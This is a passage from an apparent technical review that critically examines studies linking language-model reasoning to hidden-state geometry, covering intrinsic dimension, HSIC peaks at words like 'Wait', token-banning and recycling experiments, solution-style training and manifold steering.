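Larger models in the same series also usually do better on benchmarks, so ranking models by parameter count might give a high rank correlation too. Ma and colleagues compare the full score with dimension alone and with dimension combined with V, but not with V alone, parameter count or answer length, which would be the most important comparisons. The models belong to a few closely related families, so 20 of them provide less evidence than 20 unrelated models would. A good test would be to rank models of the same width after cutting their answers to the same number of tokens.

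### Harder problems and early prediction

Masoomi and colleagues compare problems instead of models, using traces from three Qwen2.5 models (0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters) on 86 problems from MATH500, a set of competition mathematics questions. They find that harder problems produce traces with a higher effective dimension, a measure of how the trace's variance is distributed. Effective dimension identifies hard problems with an AUROC of 0.90 for the smallest model, 0.94 for the middle one and 0.96 for the largest.

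This does not contradict Ma and colleagues' low values, because a trace can be locally low-dimensional and still spread over many linear directions. But if effective dimension counts those directions, it will tend to rise with the length of the answer. If states vary evenly in thousands of directions, capturing 95% of the variance takes about 94 principal components for a trace of 100 tokens and about 474 for one of 500. Harder problems usually get longer answers, so effective dimension adds information beyond token count only if it predicts difficulty among answers of equal length.

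Masoomi and colleagues also use the first 20% of a solution's tokens to predict whether it will be correct, with an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.88. Their predictor uses seven features other than effective dimension, including the trace's average position, its speed and its first hidden state. It also works on questions outside its training data.

The features also work on new questions, which rules out simple memorisation, but they may still reflect how hard a question is, since any solution to a hard question is likely to be wrong. Anderson provides some evidence that early states contain a lot of information about the outcome. A network that sees only the state at the end of the prompt and the first step after it can predict the final state of a legal analysis. From this prediction, a trained decoder recovers 63.6% of the answers, ten percentage points above the baselines.

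The 20% cut also could not be used to stop failing solutions early, because a solution's length is unknown until it ends. The cut may also give the predictor information about the solution's length, since measures such as dispersion can depend on how many tokens they cover. Using the first 100 tokens of every solution would avoid both problems.

### What changes while dimension stays the same

Polo and colleagues use a task in which they know what the model must compute at each step. The model, Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, evaluates nested logical expressions such as "((True and False) or (True xor True))" one operation at a time in a fixed format. Writing out the steps raises its accuracy on expressions with 31 operations to 98%, from about 60% when it answers immediately.

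The fixed format lets Polo and colleagues compare all the problems at the same point, such as the colon after "Result", just before the model writes "True" or "False". They measure manifold capacity, or how easily a flat boundary can separate the problems where an operation's value is true from those where it is false. They project the states onto random subspaces and find the smallest number of dimensions, N*, at which separation succeeds half the time. The capacity is 2/N*, so it is 0.1 when N* is 20 and 0.4 when N* is 5.

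The capacity for an operation peaks just before the model writes the operation's value, drops quickly, and has a smaller peak when a later operation requires the value. Linear probes can still recover the value with over 90% accuracy while the model works on the next two operations, even though the capacity has fallen almost to its baseline. The information is still present, but a few random directions can no longer separate the true cases from the false ones.

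Dimension hardly changes throughout, with both TwoNN and the participation ratio staying at about 10. A nearly flat cloud with about ten equally important directions would produce this agreement between a local and a global measure, so these data give no reason to assume a curved surface. The arrangement of the states can change in step with the reasoning while the number of directions stays constant, so a researcher who recorded only dimension would miss the change.

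Polo and colleagues see the peaks as evidence of active reasoning, but a model about to write "True" or "False" has to separate the two cases whether it is computing the value or copying it. The later, smaller peak occurs when the model copies a value it has already written. Computation may explain the difference in height, but the peaks alone do not establish this.

### Reasoning or ordinary text

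Low dimension in reasoning traces is evidence about reasoning only if text without reasoning, such as stories and summaries, gives different values. A fair comparison would use text of the same length from the same model, with a similar amount of repetition, and would exclude adjacent tokens from each state's neighbours.

Ma and colleagues come closest to running this control. They replace their questions with "non-cognitive or weakly structured prompts" and state that the stable, compact manifolds do not appear. They give neither the prompts nor any numbers, so readers cannot tell how large the difference was or whether the answers were equally long.

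That statement covers all three controls, but the other two raise doubts about it. One shuffles the order of the states in each trace. Neither the distances between points nor the matrix ZZᵀ depends on order, so shuffling cannot change the dimension or information volume, or make the compact manifolds disappear. The other control shortens the traces to check that unusually long answers are not responsible for the result. If shortening the traces makes the manifolds disappear, the result does depend on length.

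On the logic task, one could run a cleaner control by asking the model to copy a complete solution from the prompt and comparing its hidden states with those from solving the same problem unaided. If the two outputs match word for word, they have the same length, vocabulary and repetition, and can be compared token by token. The prompts would still differ, but one could partly offset this by including the solution to a different problem in the prompt for the unaided run. A difference in dimension between the two traces would then be hard to attribute to the text the model wrote.

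## Experiments that alter the reasoning

Comparing the hidden states of different answers can show that two quantities change together, but to test whether one causes the other, researchers have to change one and see whether the other changes. Qian and colleagues stopped models from writing certain words, such as "Wait" and "So", and accuracy fell. Prasad and colleagues trained a model on the same problems with different styles of solution, and accuracy depended strongly on the style. Neither group changed only the mutual information or only the dimension of the hidden states, so neither experiment shows that these quantities affect reasoning.

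### Peaks at "Wait" and "So"

Qian and colleagues studied six reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought, on 100 problems from the MATH training set. At each step, they took the final-layer hidden state from which the model predicts its next token. They used HSIC, the kernel measure of dependence, to compare it with the model's hidden state for the reference answer. In the final version of the paper, this answer includes the worked solution.

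A step counts as a peak if its score exceeds Q₃ + 1.5 (Q₃ − Q₁), where Q₁ and Q₃ are the first and third quartiles of the scores in that trace. Five of the models are versions of Qwen or Llama that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 model. Qian and colleagues compared each of these five with the model it was trained from.

| Reasoning model | Steps at peaks | Average score | Average score before reasoning training |
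|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.5% | 3.30 | 2.20 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.8% | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 3.6% | 3.35 | 1.31 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 2.1% | 4.04 | 1.77 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 3.2% | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| QwQ-32B | 1.1% | not given | not given |

Qian and colleagues identified the words at the peaks by finding the most probable next token for each peak's hidden state. Common results include "So", "Let", "Hmm" and "Wait", but also "The" and "To". They call these thinking tokens. The traces average between 490 and 512 tokens, which suggests a cut-off at 512. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens on competition problems, so the peaks may come mostly from the openings of solutions.

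The rule would find about as many peaks in random numbers as it finds in the models' scores. If the scores followed a normal distribution, 0.35% of steps would count as peaks, and if they followed an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail, 4.8% would. The rates for all six models fall within this range.

Qian and colleagues suggest that reasoning training produces the peaks, because peaks stand out less in the original models. They measure a peak's height as its distance from the median score, divided by the interquartile range. Reasoning training raises the average height from 3.36 to 4.52 for Llama-8B, but only from 2.55 to 2.60 for Qwen-32B. The average scores rise in all five pairs of original and reasoning-trained models. However, longer hidden-state vectors can also raise HSIC, so higher scores may not mean that the hidden states contain more information about the answer.

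### What the score measures

HSIC requires many pairs of observations. Szabó and Kalinke (2024), in *The Minimax Rate of HSIC Estimation*, report that the error of existing estimators shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs, and that no estimator can do better. A single step of a trace provides only one pair, and with n = 1 the formula divides zero by zero.

The appendix to Qian and colleagues' paper gives the formula without defining n, but a later study suggests that the coordinates of each hidden state may serve as the samples. In *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026) follow the same implementation and use a subset of 512 coordinates from each hidden state. A subset would make sense in that case, because the similarity tables would have one row per coordinate and become very large for long vectors.

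If so, each sample is a pair of numbers, one coordinate of the hidden state and the same coordinate of the answer's state. HSIC is high when coordinates that have similar values in one vector also have similar values in the other. If the bandwidth σ is much larger than the differences between coordinates, the formula reduces to

HSIC ≈ c² / σ⁴,

where c is the covariance between the two lists of numbers. For the vectors (3, 1, −1, −3) and (2, 2, −2, −2), c is 5.3. Doubling every number in the first vector doubles c and quadruples the score, while reversing all its signs leaves the score unchanged. The score would therefore measure how closely two vectors resemble or mirror each other, with an advantage for long vectors, rather than mutual information.

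A measure of resemblance could peak at "So" and "Wait" even if the model had made no progress. A final-layer state largely determines the next token. If Qian and colleagues take the answer's state from its last token, that state predicts what would follow a finished solution, which is often the start of a new sentence. The states just before "So", "Let" and "Wait" also predict the start of a sentence, so they would resemble the answer's state.

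The results on medical exam questions fit this explanation. The peak words there include "She" and "He", which often begin a sentence about a patient but don't express reflection. One could test the explanation by scoring each trace against the worked solution to a different problem. If the peaks stayed in the same places, they would not depend on the correct answer.

### A partial replication

Yauw and colleagues looked for peaks in three of the same models, using 200 problems each from mathematics, programming, logic and common sense. Their results depend heavily on the bandwidth, σ. On logic problems, 42% of Qwen-7B's traces had at least one peak with σ = 10, none did with σ = 25 or 50, and 61% did with σ = 200. On mathematics and programming, the peaks were mostly at punctuation and spaces when the bandwidth was narrow, and at words such as "So" and "Let" when it was wide. Qian and colleagues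 chose σ by searching between 50 and 400 but don't state what they were optimising. That choice may partly explain the prominence of thinking tokens.

Between 63% and 94% of the peaks occurred at tokens whose prediction settled only in the last 15% of the layers. Yauw and colleagues conclude that the peaks mark the important tokens among those that require a lot of computation. They also describe late settling as common, so the high percentages are not very informative.

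They also report that peaks distinguish genuine reasoning from lucky guesses. Each model attempted every mathematics problem three times. A problem is "genuine" if the model was right all three times and at least one peak recurred in all three solutions, and "lucky" if the model was right at least once but no peak recurred. Qwen-14B had 68 genuine and 120 lucky problems, which add up to 188, the number of problems it solved all three times. The model therefore solved the lucky problems as consistently as the genuine ones, and the two groups differ only in whether a peak recurred. The totals for the other two models also match.

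Yauw and colleagues report that genuine problems have fewer and weaker peaks, but the sign of this result seems to be reversed. For 106 of the 200 problems, none of Qwen-14B's three solutions had a peak. A genuine problem needs a recurring peak, so none of these 106 is genuine. At most 12 of them can be problems the model never solved, so at least 94 must be lucky. Most lucky problems therefore have no peaks, while every genuine problem has at least one. This difference follows from the definitions, so it is not evidence about the quality of the reasoning.

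### Why the error bounds do not apply to single peaks

Qian and colleagues use their two bounds on the error rate to argue that peaks should help a model answer correctly. The bounds contain the total information that a sequence of hidden states carries about the answer, which is a sum over steps:

I = I(Y; h₁) + I(Y; h₂ | h₁) + I(Y; h₃ | h₁, h₂) + …

Each term is the information that a step adds to what the earlier states contain. A state can have high mutual information with the answer but add nothing. Suppose a question has four equally likely answers and the first two states both identify the correct one. Each state has 2 bits of mutual information with the answer, but the terms in the sum are 2 and 0.

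The exact values are even less helpful for an ordinary benchmark. The first generated state almost always identifies the question, so the first term equals H(Y) and the rest are zero. The upper bound, which applies to the best possible guess, not the model's own answer, is then zero for every model.

The bounds also don't apply to HSIC, so a high score at one step doesn't imply a lower error rate. In the final version, Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the total information has an upper limit and that long reasoning can accumulate errors. They suggest adding a term for this noise but don't specify its form.

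*Think or Not?* (Yong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) addresses individual steps more directly by proposing InfoGain, a measure of the information each step contributes. A step-by-step measure like this is closer to the terms in the sum than a separate comparison of each state with the answer is. The paper also describes a trade-off between the length of reasoning and its efficiency.

### Banning the peak words

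To test whether thinking tokens matter, Qian and colleagues set the probability of some of them to zero, so the models could not write them. They measured accuracy on GSM8K, MATH500 and AIME24, a set of 30 difficult competition problems from 2024. Accuracy dropped substantially, while banning the same number of other tokens, chosen at random, had little or no effect. They plot the results for each model and benchmark but give no numerical accuracies for this experiment.

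The decline was uneven, and accuracy sometimes rose as Qian and colleagues banned more tokens. They attribute this to substitutions. For example, a model that cannot write "Wait" may write "But wait" instead. Banning a token therefore does not always prevent the behaviour that normally follows it.

The researchers intervened directly by banning the thinking tokens, so the drop in accuracy is good evidence that the models rely on them. But the comparison with random tokens may be weak. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. If a solution uses 300 different tokens and the researchers ban ten at random from the whole vocabulary, the ban has only about a 2% chance of affecting the solution. The thinking tokens include very common words such as "The" and "To", so banning them changes the text far more often. A fairer comparison would ban other words that are equally common.

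Even with that control, the experiment would show only that the words matter, not that they matter because HSIC peaks there. The ban applies to a word everywhere, including places without a peak. It also removes the reasoning that the word leads to. For instance, a reasoning model often rechecks a calculation after "Wait", and losing that check could lower accuracy regardless of what the hidden state contained. To test the peaks themselves, researchers could ban "So" only at peaks and compare the results with banning it equally often elsewhere.

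Uncertainty about the next token is another possible explanation. In 2025, Shenzhi Wang and colleagues found that the highest-entropy tokens in a chain of thought often include words such as "wait" and "thus", where the reasoning can take different directions. In reinforcement learning, they updated models using only the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy. This worked about as well as using all the tokens for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and better for larger models.

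Next-token entropy can be computed without a reference answer. If it identifies the important tokens as well as HSIC does, comparing hidden states with the answer adds nothing. Researchers could test this by computing both quantities on the same traces, then intervening at tokens where one is high and the other is low.

### Recycling hidden states and forcing more reasoning

Qian and colleagues also tried to improve accuracy by sending some hidden states through the same layer twice, a method they call representation recycling. Locating peaks requires the reference answer, which isn't available when a model solves a new problem, so they recycle a state whenever the model writes one of the thinking tokens.

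Recycling improved the accuracy of the distilled Llama-8B and Qwen-7B models on all three benchmarks. The only gain reported as a number is a relative improvement of 20% for Llama-8B on AIME24. The benchmark has 30 problems, so this could mean 18 correct answers instead of 15. Even if the model solved three more problems with recycling and lost none, this would be weak evidence, because three changes would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time if gains and losses were equally likely.

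The recycling experiment's only baseline is the unmodified model. An extra pass through a layer might help at any token, so showing that the location matters would also require recycling states at ordinary words. The layer was chosen empirically, and if the test benchmarks were used to choose it, the reported gains would be too high.

Another experiment added a thinking token to the end of Llama-8B's output, which made the model continue reasoning. On GSM8K, the original model's accuracy stopped improving beyond a limit of 1,024 tokens, but it kept rising with forced continuation. On AIME24, forced continuation slightly lowered accuracy at some intermediate limits and raised it above 6,144 tokens.

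Both versions had the same length limit, but the original could stop early and leave much of it unused. The gains may therefore come from the additional reasoning rather than from the word that triggered it. Extending the reasoning with a neutral word would help separate the two explanations. Prasad and colleagues also point to conflicting results from earlier studies, some of which found that extending reasoning with "wait" lowers accuracy.

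### Training on different styles of reasoning

In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (ICML 2026), Prasad and colleagues changed the solutions that a model learns from. They used the parameter-based intrinsic dimension, which is the fewest trainable parameters a model needs to reach a set accuracy.

The researchers used larger models to write solutions to the GSM8K training problems in different styles, and discarded those with wrong final answers. Each style had between 6,200 and 7,500 examples. They then trained Gemma-3 4B on each style with 30 different numbers of trainable parameters, from very small LoRA corrections to full-size ones, and recorded the smallest number of parameters that reached 63% accuracy on the training problems.

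The 63% threshold is 90% of the best training accuracy that any style achieved after one pass through the data with full-size corrections. Using the same threshold for every style is important because a poor style would have an easier target if each had to reach 90% of its own best result.

To measure generalisation, they tested the trained models on the GSM8K test set and five variants with altered wording, irrelevant sentences or harder arithmetic. The accuracies below are geometric means over all six test sets. Perplexity is higher when the model, before this training, assigns the solutions lower probability.

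| Style of solution | Trainable parameters needed (millions) | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 5,246 | 7.2% | 91.3 |
| Answer after filler text | 2,730 | 8.2% | 59.1 |
| Short explanation | 3.9 | 32.6% | 2.7 |
| Short explanation with eight irrelevant steps | 1,969 | 11.7% | 2.9 |
| Critical-thinking structure | 104 | 37.5% | 3.1 |
| Unrestricted explanation by Gemma-3 27B | 2.1 | 42.0% | 1.8 |
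| Program that a computer runs | 1.5 | 46.2% | 1.8 |

The filler text makes the model write more tokens without any reasoning, and it barely improves accuracy, so longer output alone is not enough. Across all 14 styles, accuracy has a rank correlation of only 0.31 with length, but 0.93 with the number of parameters. The parameter correlation is 0.75 for the smaller Gemma-3 1B, and it stays between 0.72 and 0.94 across both models when Prasad and colleagues use different thresholds.

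Much of the high correlation comes from the large gap between good and poor styles. Among the seven styles that needed fewer than 4 million parameters, the rank correlation is only about 0.5, which could easily be chance with so few styles. The measure is therefore better at identifying poor styles than at choosing between good ones.

Perplexity predicts accuracy fairly well, with a correlation of 0.82 for the 4B model and 0.63 for the 1B model. It might explain the result more simply, since a style that resembles what the model already writes should require fewer changes to its weights. But it doesn't account for the effect of irrelevant steps. Adding eight of them to short explanations hardly changes perplexity, while accuracy falls by almost two thirds and the number of parameters needed rises about 500-fold.

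Incorrect explanations have a similar effect. When Prasad and colleagues made half of the short explanations incorrect, the number of parameters needed rose from 3.9 million to 2.7 billion, and accuracy fell from 32.6% to 20.6%. They argue that incorrect explanations don't provide a consistent rule that a model can learn with few parameters.

They also tested four styles on other kinds of task. On algorithmic tasks, such as converting numbers between bases, programs needed the fewest parameters and gave the best accuracy. On a group that included number sequences and rotating a coloured cube, giving only the answer needed the fewest parameters and worked best, so writing out reasoning doesn't always make a task easier to learn. Ranking the styles by number of parameters matched their order of accuracy exactly in both groups, whereas ranking them by perplexity reversed that order in the second.

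Prasad and colleagues explain the link to generalisation with the minimum description length principle, which treats learning as data compression. A model with few trainable parameters has limited room to memorise thousands of unrelated answers, so if it still reaches the threshold, it has probably learned something that applies to many problems. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't show that a low parameter count causes good generalisation, because a clear, accurate solution could produce both.

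The result concerns how much a model has to change to learn a task, which does not determine the shape of its hidden states. Suppose training adjusts a single number that multiplies a component of the hidden states, and this component varies in 100 directions. Changing the number from zero to one adds 100 dimensions to the cloud of hidden states, although only one parameter changed. Training thousands of parameters could instead rotate the cloud and leave its dimension the same. Prasad and colleagues also distinguish their measure from the dimension of a data manifold. To connect the two, researchers could measure the dimension of the hidden states in the models trained on each style, using the same problems and answers of similar length.

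### Moving hidden states towards or away from a manifold

The reasoning-manifold hypothesis links failure to the position of the hidden states, so the most direct test is to move them. Li and colleagues only observed distances between correct and wrong answers, and we can't determine from these whether leaving the manifold causes a mistake or a mistake moves the states. Recycling changes hidden states, but doesn't move them towards or away from an estimated manifold.

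In 2025, Yao Huang and colleagues published a more relevant method called manifold steering. It aims to reduce overthinking, in which a model keeps checking an answer it has already found. They identified a direction in hidden-state space associated with overthinking and pushed the states the opposite way. This helped at first, but the benefit levelled off and then declined as they pushed harder. They attributed the problem to parts of the push that lay outside the low-dimensional region the states normally occupy, and removed those parts by projecting the push onto a flat subspace. In distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, this reduced generated tokens by up to 71%, while accuracy on several mathematics benchmarks stayed the same or improved.

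This suggests that changes to hidden states do less damage when they follow directions in which the states already vary. The result is weaker evidence for a manifold specific to correct reasoning, because the method targets the length of the reasoning and uses a flat subspace. Ordinary text also produces hidden states that vary much more in some directions than in others.

Adding random noise would not be an adequate test either. If the states lie near a 20-dimensional surface in a 4,096-dimensional space, on average only about 0.5% of a random push's squared length is along the surface. Nearly any random push would therefore move states off the surface, and a drop in accuracy could simply mean that the push was too large. Researchers would need to compare pushes of the same length along and away from the surface, using correct answers that they had not used to estimate it. Even then, a push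 along the surface could do more harm than a push away from it, because it might change the content of the reasoning, for example by replacing one number with another.

Moving the state of a failed answer towards the manifold could give the model the result without improving its reasoning, because the nearest correct state may come from another solution to the same question and already contain the answer. To avoid this, one could estimate the manifold from other questions and remove only the part of the failed state that lies off it. If this improved accuracy more than equally large changes in other directions, it would be evidence that distance from the manifold contributes to failure.
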